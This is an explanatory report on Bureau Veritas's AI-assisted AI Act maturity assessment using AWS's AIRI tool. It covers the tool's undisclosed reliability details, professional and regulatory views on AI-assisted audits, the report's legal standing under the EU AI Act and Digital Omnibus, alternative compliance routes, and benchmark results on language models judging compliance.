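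AWS has not disclosed which language models AIRI uses, how many times it repeats an evaluation, where it sets the threshold, or how it groups the conclusions. It also has not disclosed the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues used 1. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so the entropy will be close to zero however poor the evidence is. Without these details, an outsider cannot interpret a statement that AIRI's verdicts are consistent.

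### The office assistant with 29 findings

AWS illustrates the whole procedure with the office assistant from its calendar attack example. In this hypothetical case, a development team has built a first version of the assistant and runs AIRI before putting the assistant into service. The team begins with the document review, which covers the design, the infrastructure and the organisation's policies. AWS does not describe any direct test of the assistant, so the results may rest on documents alone.

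AIRI checks the assistant against hundreds of controls. The pass rate is just above 50%, and the overall risk is rated "Medium". AWS reports 8 critical, 7 high and 14 medium findings. The most serious are mainly in safety, controllability and security, while the assistant does better in governance, fairness and transparency. After people validate the results, the team gets a dashboard with recommendations, such as adding traceable references to the assistant's answers or blocking inputs that could introduce bias. Each recommendation comes with AWS products that could close the gap.

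These numbers add up to 29 findings, which is hard to reconcile with the pass rate. "Hundreds" of controls means at least 200, and if slightly more than half of 200 passed, nearly 100 did not. AWS does not explain the difference. AIRI may combine several failed controls into one finding, so that a missing confirmation step counts once even though it breaks five requirements. AWS may also have left out many low-severity findings. Some controls may not apply to an office assistant, and AIRI may count them as not passed.

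AIRI's 29 findings may combine related failures, which would make them a convenient list of things to fix. But if AIRI leaves out the minor failures, a client could fix all 29 and still fail dozens of controls. A maturity report from Bureau Veritas should therefore state how many controls the assessors checked, how many the client failed, and which failures belong to which finding.

The overall rating is also puzzling. An assistant gets a "Medium" rating despite eight critical findings that, according to AWS's example, could let an attacker steal confidential data. AWS rightly considers the distribution of findings more informative than the total score, because an average can hide a dangerous gap behind many small successes. A pass rate also has little meaning under the AI Act, because a high-risk system has to meet all the applicable requirements, so good logs do not make up for missing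 human oversight.

The example shows what AIRI's output looks like but does not validate it. To validate AIRI, AWS would need systems with known faults, or a panel of experienced auditors who assess the same files without seeing AIRI's verdicts. It could then report how often AIRI passes controls that the auditors fail, and how often it fails controls that they pass. AWS has published neither error rate. Researchers have tested how accurately other language models judge compliance, but those results do not show how accurate AIRI is.

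AWS also promotes AIRI as a continuous service. It can connect to a team's development tools and repeat the assessment whenever someone changes the code, the architecture or a policy. This suits AI products because a vendor may update its software every week, and an audit report describes only the version the auditors saw. Bureau Veritas lists "continuous governance" among the benefits in its fact sheet, but it has not said whether clients can keep using AIRI after the audit.

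Variation between runs also makes repeated assessments hard to compare. If the pass rate rises from 51% to 54% after an update, the team may have improved the product, or a few borderline controls may have received different results by chance. The team could find out by running AIRI several times on the unchanged version and measuring how much the pass rate varies. AWS gives no figure for this variation, and without one, a small increase on the dashboard is little evidence that the product has improved.

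### The Ryanair assessment

The only customer named in the two posts is Ryanair, the Irish low-cost airline. *Governance by design* reports that AWS's Innovation Center evaluated Ryanair's cabin crew app with AI, using Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to language models. The post presents this evaluation directly after describing AIRI, as a practical example, but does not name AIRI in that passage. AWS probably used AIRI or an early version of it.

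The app seems to be Ryanair Connect. According to Amazon's July 2026 press release, *Ryanair and AWS extend agreement for another 5 years*, crew use it to see their schedules and flight details, request leave and swap shifts. It also contains a chatbot, built on Bedrock, that answers questions about company policies and training. A chatbot like this is well suited to direct testing because the assessors can check its answers, such as how a flight attendant should report sick, against the written policies.

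AWS claims that the evaluation made it possible to measure risks that had been hard to quantify, and that Ryanair can apply the same approach to its other AI systems. But AWS reports none of the measurements. It does not say how many controls the Innovation Center checked, what it found, or whether Ryanair changed the app as a result, and the July press release does not mention the evaluation. The case is evidence that AWS has carried out an AI-assisted assessment for a large company, on a product that runs on AWS's own technology, but not that the assessment was accurate.

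## Three views of audits done with AI

AWS has published no error rates for AIRI, so opinions about AI-assisted audits rest mostly on general arguments. The companies that sell these audits emphasise speed and coverage. Professional auditors and the bodies that supervise them accept the software as long as a person makes the judgment and takes responsibility for it. Some researchers doubt that any audit protects the public unless its criteria are settled and outsiders can see the results.

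Bureau Veritas's service itself seems to have drawn no prominent public criticism. The company launched it only in April 2026 and has published no sample report, so outsiders have had little to examine. The objections below concern AI-assisted audits, or audits of AI, in general.

### The argument from speed and scale

AWS argues that AI agents behave less predictably than conventional software. A test of a conventional program passes or fails, but an agent may choose different tools each time, and its answers range from excellent to invented. AWS concludes that rules written for stable software no longer fit, and that companies relying on manual oversight will struggle to use agents widely.

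Suppose a vendor of hiring software releases an update every week. The product would change several times during a four-week manual audit. If the next audit were a year away, an update that accidentally removed the recruiter's override button could go unnoticed for most of that year. AIRI could flag the missing button the same day if it ran continuously.

Coverage is another attraction. Auditors have always worked from samples because they can't check everything. *Audit's not-so-secret agents* (Alkan, 2026) describes how AI is removing that limit in financial audits. The accounting firm EY processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, and in April 2026 it handed part of this work to AI agents. Its competitor KPMG also wants to analyse whole data sets instead of samples.

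The same reasoning applies to controls. If a product fails 15 of 300 controls and an auditor has time to check 30 at random, the auditor will find one or two failures on average, and about one time in five will find none. A good auditor would do better by picking the riskiest controls, but software that checks all 300 has a chance of catching every failure.

Bureau Veritas also promises consistent assessments across systems and organisations. This matters to a firm with auditors in many countries, since an auditor in Madrid may be stricter than a colleague in Milan. AWS claims that AIRI "reasons over evidence the way an auditor would, but continuously and at scale". Language models' assessments vary too, but AWS can measure the variation by repeating an evaluation, while human auditors are rarely paid to assess the same file repeatedly.

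Expertise is also scarce. AWS cites a McKinsey survey of more than 750 business leaders in 38 countries, over half of whom named gaps in knowledge as the main obstacle to responsible AI. If automation makes audits cheaper, more companies can afford one. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so without a quick audit many of them would probably have no outside check. That is a good reason to tolerate some imperfection in the software, provided its extent is known.

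Bureau Veritas is more cautious than its supplier. It says on its service page that "only experienced auditors can provide" accountability and judgment, and the auditing profession says the same.

### The argument for a responsible human auditor

Many auditors use AI enthusiastically. The European Court of Auditors (2026), which audits the EU's finances, devoted an issue of its journal to AI and the EU's digital transition. In one article Emanuele Fossati, the court's head of AI strategy and adoption, explains how its staff use AI to sort lists of thousands of EU-funded projects and to compare versions of a law. They also used it to compare the court's past recommendations with new legislative proposals in less than 48 hours, which would have taken weeks by hand.

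That is about the saving Bureau Veritas promises, but at the court it applied to the preparation, and the auditors then had to verify the evidence. Fossati argues that nobody can outsource professional judgment to a tool and that auditors remain fully responsible for their conclusions. They should also keep their instructions to the model and its outputs as part of the audit evidence, so that someone else can retrace the work.

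The court is testing an agent that resembles AIRI more closely. It helps auditors answer a fixed list of questions about public procurement, using the relevant laws, audit manuals and evidence. The auditors had to turn their usual questions into instructions for the model, then test and rewrite them until the answers were satisfactory. They also had to spell out much of what an experienced auditor considers obvious, because the agent would otherwise produce irrelevant observations. Fossati calls the early results impressively consistent and correct but gives no figures. The court plans more validation before it uses the agent widely.

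In its *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030*, the court adds that AI agents need robust human oversight, which may delay some of the efficiency gains. Checking takes time, so an audit firm that promises a much shorter audit with thorough human review should be able to explain how it will make time for that review.

At a 2026 conference of ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Andrew Likierman said that AI is "brilliant at helping us exercise judgement" but cannot exercise it itself, according to ICAEW's *Professional judgement in the age of AI*. His claim about what models can do is open to dispute, especially as they improve. The case for a human auditor is harder to dispute when it rests on responsibility, because a professional body can discipline an auditor but not a program. Whether a recruiter has an "effective" way to override a rejection is partly a matter of opinion,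 and whoever decides it should have to give reasons and face consequences for a careless answer.

Accreditation bodies have drawn a firm line here. In a joint bulletin, UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), the British and German bodies explain how existing standards apply to certifiers and laboratories that use AI. They distinguish three degrees of reliance:

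- **Administrative support** carries the least risk. Translating routine e-mails belongs here, but translating technical documents that assessors will use as evidence does not.
- **Advice to the people who decide** requires competent staff and proof that the system works. The certifier also has to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
- **Delegating the final decision** on conformity to AI is not allowed under the current accreditation rules.

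AIRI would fall into the middle category if auditors actually reconsider its verdicts. If an auditor signs off 300 of them without opening the files, the software's output is in practice the decision, and the auditor's approval is only a formality. The bulletin covers only accredited work, and Bureau Veritas says its assessment is neither a formal compliance audit nor a certification, so the ban probably does not apply to the maturity report.

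The earlier British version of the bulletin is more detailed about daily practice. UKAS (2025) expects accredited bodies to validate an AI system before using it and to publish how they did so. If the system later gives questionable results, they should take it out of service and work out which past assessments it affected. Clients should be able to complain about an output they believe is wrong, and someone not previously involved should decide the complaint. A vendor whose settings file AIRI had overlooked would benefit from this procedure. Bureau Veritas could adopt all this voluntarily, and publishing the validation would answer many of the doubts about AIRI.

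The testing and certification industry has a similar view. In *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World*, its trade association, TIC Council (2026), welcomes tools for document review as long as they do not fully automate the conclusions of a certification. It would allow more automation for low-risk, repeatable tasks than for decisions that affect safety. It also distinguishes human oversight, which means supervising the system and checking its output, from human accountability, which means an identified person or company is responsible for the decision. An audit can have one without the other. For example, a senior auditor might sign a report that nobody has checked, or a team might check every page under a contract that does not specify who is liable for mistakes.

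Auditors of company accounts face the same issues, and their regulators have begun to respond. Alkan reports that the Dutch financial markets regulator made AI tools in audits a priority for 2026, and that Germany's audit regulator updated its guidance on AI in June. *The Scope and Extent of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), a paper on the website of Poland's audit regulator, treats how far auditors are legally liable for results generated by algorithms as an open question.

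Relying on human judgment also has a weakness, because auditors need practice to acquire it. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is taking over the tasks that used to train junior staff, such as document review. Juniors will increasingly review a machine's findings without having done the work themselves. If they are worse at spotting its mistakes, human review will become less reliable as firms depend on it more.

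### The argument about audit washing

Even a competent audit can fail to protect people. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) warns that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, can give false assurance that a company complies with the law. The term "audit-washing" follows "greenwashing", in which a company advertises environmental virtues it doesn't have. On this view, whether a person or a program reads the documents matters little compared with what the auditor measures, what the auditor gets to see and who learns the result.

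The criteria come first because favourable criteria can make almost any product look good. An auditor could find that hiring software treats men and women equally but never test whether it rejects older applicants. At a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), the Japanese law professor Hiroki Hibuka said there are no common benchmarks for values such as privacy and fairness. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, added that existing tests are narrow and soon out of date. Many are fixed lists of questions, although people use the models in long and unpredictable conversations.

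The gap is closing in places. Germany's institute of auditors has issued a standard for auditing AI systems, PS 861, according to Alkan.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only enter inputs and read outputs will miss faults, and that access to the model's inner workings, its training data and the developer's own test results would reveal more. In a voluntary audit, the client largely decides what to hand over, so it can leave out what it wants to hide.

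New York City's experience with publishing audit results in hiring is discouraging. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law leaves employers much discretion over whether it covers their software, so neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell which of the others were breaking it.

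None of these people were discussing Bureau Veritas, but their concerns apply to any voluntary assessment that lets the client publish a favorable report and withhold a damning one. Bureau Veritas advertises that its assessment shows regulators, customers and investors that the client takes AI governance seriously, and a customer could easily take that to mean the product is compliant.

A confidential report can still benefit applicants who never hear of the audit, for example by leading the vendor to repair the override button. A vendor may also be franker with an auditor who will not publish. The audit-washing argument is therefore much stronger against using such a report as public proof than against commissioning one.

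Some critics want to strengthen outside audits instead of abandoning them. At the same panel, Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom proposed that governments authorise independent organisations to verify AI systems. Regulators would set the outcomes, such as child safety, and the organisations would develop the tests. If a company passed, a court would presume that it had taken proper care unless someone proved otherwise. This presumption would give companies a reason to pay for verification, which Hibuka doubted they would otherwise do. It would also make a weak test more harmful, because a company could use the result to defend itself against people its product had injured.

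### Where the views part

All three groups could accept software that searches a vendor's files and a human auditor who signs the report. They disagree about how far anyone should rely on the result, and the disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. **What is the report worth in law?** Bureau Veritas sells the service as a way to assess and demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Accreditation bodies reserve decisions on conformity for people working under recognised standards, and critics of audit washing fear that customers will not notice the difference.
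2. **Can a language model judge compliance?** AWS claims that AIRI reasons as an auditor would. Likierman denies that AI can exercise judgment, while the critics want criteria and test results that outsiders can check for themselves.
3. **Is the auditor independent, and who answers for mistakes?** Bureau Veritas calls its report independent. The auditing profession relies on an impartial person who takes responsibility, and the critics ask how impartial an auditor can be when the client pays and AWS supplies the software.

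## What the report is worth under the AI Act

Bureau Veritas's maturity report has no legal status under the AI Act. The Act does not provide for such a report, no authority has to accept one, and a provider that receives an excellent one must still carry out its own conformity assessment. The report can help a company prepare for that assessment or show a regulator that the company took its duties seriously. How much it helps depends on the criteria the auditors used, and the EU had not finished any of the standards meant to provide those criteria when the service began.

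### Four descriptions of one service

Bureau Veritas has described the service in at least four ways:

| Source | Wording | What a customer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, April 2026 | Helps enterprises "assess and demonstrate their compliance" | The report proves compliance |
| Fact sheet | "credible third-party certification report" | Bureau Veritas has certified the product |
| VivaTech announcement, June 2026 | "Responsible AI Audit solution" | An auditor has checked the product against fixed criteria |
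| Service page | "not a formal compliance audit or certification" | The report is preparation |

The service page describes the law correctly. The fact sheet is wrong, because nobody issues a certificate. The press release is harder to judge, because the Act also uses the word "demonstrate". Article 11 requires the provider to write its technical documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies, so a vendor of hiring software uses its own documentation to demonstrate compliance. A regulator will want that documentation, though an outside report may make it more convincing.

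Bureau Veritas's service page lists "Demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act" among the benefits of responsible AI in general. The company claims only that the assessment itself lets clients show regulators they are "taking AI governance seriously", which is a much weaker claim and roughly accurate.

Bureau Veritas also promises on that page to prepare clients for "future regulatory assessments". For a maker of medical devices, this could mean an examination by a notified body. The Act makes the hiring vendor assess itself instead, so preparing it for its next formal assessment means helping its own staff do that assessment properly.

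The loose wording could create a legal risk for clients. Suppose a vendor answers an authority's request for evidence of compliance by sending the maturity report with a covering letter that calls it a certificate. The vendor may then have given the authority misleading information, which is a separate breach with its own fine. A bank that receives the same letter from a supplier should ask for the EU declaration of conformity, once the law requires one.

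### Presumption of conformity and evidence of diligence

The Act lets companies rely on some documents written by outsiders. Under Article 40 (in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law), authorities presume that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement.

A standard might prescribe that vendors compare their software's results across age groups. If the hiring vendor has done this as prescribed, a regulator who still thinks the data are unrepresentative has to show why. Without a standard, the vendor has to explain from scratch why its data are "sufficiently representative". A regulator can rebut the presumption, and a company may prove compliance without following the standards, but following them is usually less work.

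Article 42 adds a few narrower shortcuts. One is for products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. If they meet that law's conditions, they count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the Digital Omnibus on AI repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. A private assessment is not one of the shortcuts, whoever carries it out.

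A report could still have an indirect effect. If Bureau Veritas found that a client met every clause of a harmonised standard, the presumption would come from meeting the standard, and the report would be evidence that the client had met it. On its service page, Bureau Veritas lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act itself as its criteria, but no harmonised standard. A client that wants this evidence should have the standard written into the contract.

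The report may also count when an authority sets a fine, because the authority must consider whether the company was negligent and what measures it had in place. A dated report, with records of the repairs that followed, is good evidence on both points.

The report can also count against the client. Suppose Bureau Veritas finds in 2026 that recruiters cannot override a product's rejections, and the vendor is still selling the product unchanged in 2028. The report then proves that the vendor knew about the fault. A company therefore takes a risk by commissioning an audit if it has no budget to fix the faults.

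### Who may issue a certificate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, restates in its recitals that any outside body involved in a conformity assessment must be designated under the AI Act for the type of AI system being assessed.

A certification company applies for designation to the notifying authority of a member state, normally with an accreditation certificate. The authority checks the company's competence, independence and procedures, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The company may start work as a notified body if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate. The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO.

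Bureau Veritas does not claim an AI Act designation in any of its material on the service, and it is not certain that any body in the EU held one by early December 2026. Member states have been able to designate bodies since August 2025, when that part of the Act began to apply, but many were slow to set up the authorities that do it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, still described its overview of national authorities as a work in progress in June 2026. A client can check NANDO, but it needs to look for a designation under the AI Act specifically, because a certification group may be listed there only for other products, such as lifts or pressure vessels.

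Even a designation would not help the hiring vendor. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes that define what a notified body may assess:

- **AIP codes** cover AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.
- **AIB codes** cover the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III.
- **AIH codes** describe the underlying technology and apply together with a code from one of the other groups.

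There is no code for hiring, credit scoring or education, because providers in those areas assess their own systems. If Bureau Veritas became a notified body, it could issue an AI Act certificate for a face recognition system but not for a program that ranks job applicants.

The rules are less strict for products. A company that is already a notified body under a product law may assess the AI in those products before it is designated under the AI Act, if its earlier approval covered certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence. It must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. If a Bureau Veritas subsidiary meets these conditions for lifts, it could assess a lift's AI safety component as part of the lift's conformity assessment. That work would be separate from the maturity assessment, with a different contract and legal effect.

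### The eight pillars against Articles 9 to 15

A client could reasonably use the maturity report as a checklist for its own conformity assessment. Whether that works depends on how well the eight pillars, which seem to come from AWS, cover the legal requirements. The table compares the questions on Bureau Veritas's service page with the Act.

| Pillar | Closest rule in the Act | What the pillar leaves out or leaves unclear |
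|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Articles 13 and 14: users can interpret the output | Accuracy for particular groups of people, which the instructions must give where appropriate |
| Transparency | Article 50: people know they are dealing with AI | Article 13: instructions for the deployer |
| Controllability | Article 14: human oversight | Confirmation by two people of most remote biometric identifications |
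| Fairness | Article 10: the search for bias in the data | Where the data came from, and whether they represent the people affected |
| Safety | Article 9: reduction of risks | A risk management process that continues throughout the system's life |
| Robustness | Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Accuracy figures declared in the instructions |
| Privacy and security | Article 15: cybersecurity | Attacks peculiar to AI, such as poisoned training data |
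| Governance | Article 17: quality management; partly Articles 9 and 11 | The required contents of the technical documentation |
| None | Article 12: automatic logs | The whole article |

Transparency is the easiest pillar to misread, because a vendor could do well on it without a usable manual. Bureau Veritas asks whether users are "appropriately informed when interacting with AI systems". A chatbot labelled as a chatbot passes that test and meets one of the duties in Article 50. Article 13 concerns whether the bank that buys the hiring software receives instructions explaining the software's limits.

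The safety pillar fits some systems badly. Its question about "harmful outputs and unsafe behavior" suits a chatbot that might give dangerous advice. But a program that ranks job applicants could shut older people out of work for years without producing any single list that looks harmful. Article 9 covers that harm because it includes risks to fundamental rights. The auditors might deal with it under fairness, but the client should make sure that someone does.

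The audit has no separate pillar for logging. Unless the auditors check it under governance, a vendor whose software keeps no logs could get good results on all eight pillars and still breach Article 12.

In other places the assessment is broader than the seven articles. It covers privacy, which is mostly a matter for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It also covers the environmental impact of AI infrastructure, which Articles 9 to 15 do not limit. A client with little money for repairs therefore needs to know which findings are legal breaches and which are only good advice, but the report ranks its recommendations by risk and impact, not by whether the law requires them.

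Deployers have different duties. Under Article 27, a bank that uses AI to score consumers' creditworthiness must assess the effect on their fundamental rights before it first uses the system. None of the pillars corresponds to this duty. The Omnibus has made this duty easier to meet, since a bank can now reuse parts of its existing data protection impact assessment and the AI Office is to provide a questionnaire.

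The documentation required also depends on the client's size. Small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger small mid-caps may submit simplified technical documentation on a form the Commission must provide. Bureau Veritas sells to mid-sized companies, some of which will qualify. If AIRI compared such a company's file with the full list of contents, it could report gaps that the law allows.

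### What there was to audit against

As of 1 April 2026, no harmonised standard for the AI Act existed, and the Commission had not written common specifications. In May 2023 the Commission had asked CEN-CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together, for standards on high-risk AI. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

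An auditor in April therefore had the text of the Act, drafts of the coming standards, and general frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's. None of these specifies how accurate hiring software has to be, or how many older applicants the test data should include. Bureau Veritas had to decide these points itself or adopt AWS's answers. Its decisions may be sensible, but another auditor could legitimately have made different ones, and a regulator does not have to follow either auditor's decisions.

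The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for providers of AI, came that summer. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the text was still a draft when Bureau Veritas launched its service. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. The text became a harmonised standard only when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, although the announcement already called it one. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its application from 14 October.

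EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle, so it relates mainly to Article 17. A provider that follows it will have a procedure for testing its data, but following it does not show that the data are good enough. The standards on risk management, logging, cybersecurity and other subjects were still in development in October. An auditor has hardly any more official guidance on the product requirements in Articles 9 to 15 now than in April.

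Lawyers may also argue about how far EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the product requirements, and Article 17 is in the next section of the Act. But a paragraph the Omnibus added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections, and European Parliament Research treats the new standard like any other harmonised standard. Either way, a provider that follows it is better placed than one that follows no standard.

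Delays to the remaining standards would hurt makers of regulated products most. Where product law lets them skip assessment by a notified body, they can do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. If any requirement is still uncovered when the duties begin, these manufacturers will need a notified body, and a maturity report will not replace it.

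The way CEN-CENELEC write the standards is in dispute. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the process more open. The standards will settle much of what the Act leaves vague, including questions about fairness that are as much political as technical. Companies with staff to spare can join the committees that write them, but job applicants generally cannot.

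### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

When Bureau Veritas launched the service in April 2026, the high-risk duties for hiring software were due to apply on 2 August. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing them, but the proposal was not yet law, so vendors still had to plan for the August date.

The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

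The European Union gives its reasons in the recitals. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than the legislators had expected. The postponement covers only the high-risk duties, and other parts of the Act already apply:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
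| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
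| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

Besides granting a delay, the Omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that the AI Act governs mostly through their own laws. The Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of industrial robots that ordered an assessment against Articles 9 to 15 in spring 2026 therefore has a report on requirements that the Machinery Regulation will set out in a different form.

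### Whether to wait

The delay weakens the case for buying the service now. The hiring vendor has almost a year until December 2027, and the criteria should improve in the meantime. The standards are still missing, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the deadline. An audit done today would need repeating once the standards and guidance exist, and the product will have changed by then too.

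If a provider has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor could try to finish its current version by November 2027 and leave it unchanged. This is a poor long-term plan for software, because the vendor would have to judge whether each substantial update counts as a significant change, and the first one that does brings in all the duties at once.

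Other companies have good reasons to start early. The dates are now fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Some faults also take a long time to fix. Adding an override button might take a few weeks, but replacing training data that contain hardly any applicants over fifty could take most of a year, because the vendor has to find new data, get permission to use them, retrain the program and test it again. A vendor that discovers this problem in October 2027 will not have time to fix it before the duties begin.

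Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, goes further and argues that Europe postponed the deadline but not the duty to prove what an AI system does. This is true of the bans and the transparency rules, but not of Articles 9 to 15, under which a hiring vendor has no duty until December 2027. Brinsa is more persuasive about the regulators' plans. The European AI Board, where the member states coordinate enforcement, discussed its work on 17 September with market surveillance and conformity assessment before sale on the agenda.

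Bureau Veritas reports on its service page that 72% of executives believe their organisation is unprepared. The figure adds to the sense of urgency, but Bureau Veritas names no source for it. Feeling unprepared also does little to help a company decide whether to pay for a full assessment this year or next.

A client would probably do best to get a limited assessment now and a fuller one in 2027, and could ask Bureau Veritas to price both. A company can already find out which of its systems are high-risk, whether it is a provider or a deployer, whether its software keeps logs, and whether a person can overrule it. Future standards are unlikely to change those answers much, and the transparency duties already apply. Detailed verdicts on accuracy or data quality are worth less until the standards appear. Bureau Veritas does not advertise such a package, but it agrees the scope with each client,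 so this should be possible.

### The alternatives

A company that wants evidence of compliance has four options besides the maturity report. They cover different questions, and some companies will need more than one.

| Option | What it examines | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment under Annex VI | The AI system and the provider's quality management | Required for most Annex III systems; leads to the declaration of conformity |
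| Bureau Veritas's maturity report | The AI system and the organisation around it | None; may serve as evidence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages its AI | None; may serve as evidence |
| Legal opinion | How the law applies to the facts the client supplies | None; may serve as evidence |
| Notified body's certificate | The AI system and the provider's quality management | Counts as the outside part of a conformity assessment, where the Act provides for one |

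**Self-assessment** is the only one of these that the hiring vendor cannot avoid. Its weakness is that the people who check the product work for the company that wants to sell it. They may also overlook the same things the developers did, such as applicants who type their CVs in two columns. An outside assessment is most useful before the vendor signs its declaration, while the vendor can still correct what the assessors find.

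ISO/IEC 42001 is better established than the maturity report. The standard dates from December 2023, all certification bodies work from the same published text, and a buyer can check whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier. Bureau Veritas's maturity assessment does not give a client an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The certificate carries less weight in EU law than many buyers probably assume. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The EU therefore left it out of the harmonisation process, which is partly why EN 18286 exists. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives for AI and manages its work towards them, whereas the draft of EN 18286 defined quality as compliance with the AI Act.

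A company that already holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 or for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, can still reuse many of its procedures. Smith notes that the draft had annexes matching its structure to both standards. A company that has neither certificate and sells high-risk AI in the EU should probably begin with EN 18286.

A UK client that sells nothing in the EU has no AI Act duties for the report to support. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be more useful to such a client than the report, because customers can read the standard it is based on.

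**A legal opinion** suits a company whose main doubt is about the law. EY wrote one in December 2026 for Sidetrade, a French company whose software helps businesses collect payment from their customers. The classification of such software can depend on a few words in the Act. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a tool that predicts only when other companies will pay their invoices should fall outside that entry. A tool that also scores sole traders might fall within it. AIRI compares the software's documents with a list of controls, which is an indirect way to settle that question. If a lawyer concludes that the system is not high-risk, the company may not need an assessment against Articles 9 to 15.

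A lawyer usually relies on the client's account of how the product works and does not test it. If Sidetrade's competitor wrongly told its lawyers that its software never scores individuals, their opinion would be useless even if it were well reasoned. Bureau Veritas's direct testing could uncover the error. Neither a legal opinion nor an audit report binds a regulator or a court. However, national law often protects correspondence with an outside lawyer from disclosure, while an authority may be able to demand an auditor's report. A company that expects bad news may therefore be wise to ask the lawyer first.

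**A notified body's certificate** is the strongest of the five, but most companies that use high-risk AI cannot get one. A maker of face recognition software could use a maturity report from Bureau Veritas to find missing documents before applying to a notified body, which can refuse the certificate. The choice of auditor for that report matters, because the Act bars notified bodies from consulting for the companies they assess. If Bureau Veritas later became a notified body, it might be unable to certify a product it had helped the client fix.

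## Whether a language model can judge compliance

Since the maturity report has no legal force, its value to a client depends on whether its findings are correct. No error rates are available for AIRI itself, so the best evidence comes from tests of other language models on similar work. The strongest models of 2025 already rated compliance much as legal experts did when the documents were short and accurate. Models have done worse when they had to find the evidence themselves, and a model that reads only documents is unlikely to detect errors in how they describe the product.

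### AIReg-Bench

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) had ten language models read part of a technical file and judge whether the AI system meets one article of the AI Act, which is roughly what AIRI does in a document review.

Companies rarely publish such files, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The excerpts cover eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and each deals with Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation. One excerpt describes a traffic-warning system trained mostly on data from wealthy city districts. The outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports.

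Six people with legal training (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) served as experts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), and the researchers compared the models' scores with the median of those three scores. The experts gave the traffic system 2, 3 and 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3.

The main measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large differences more than small ones. These are the results for six of the ten models:

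| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the experts | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

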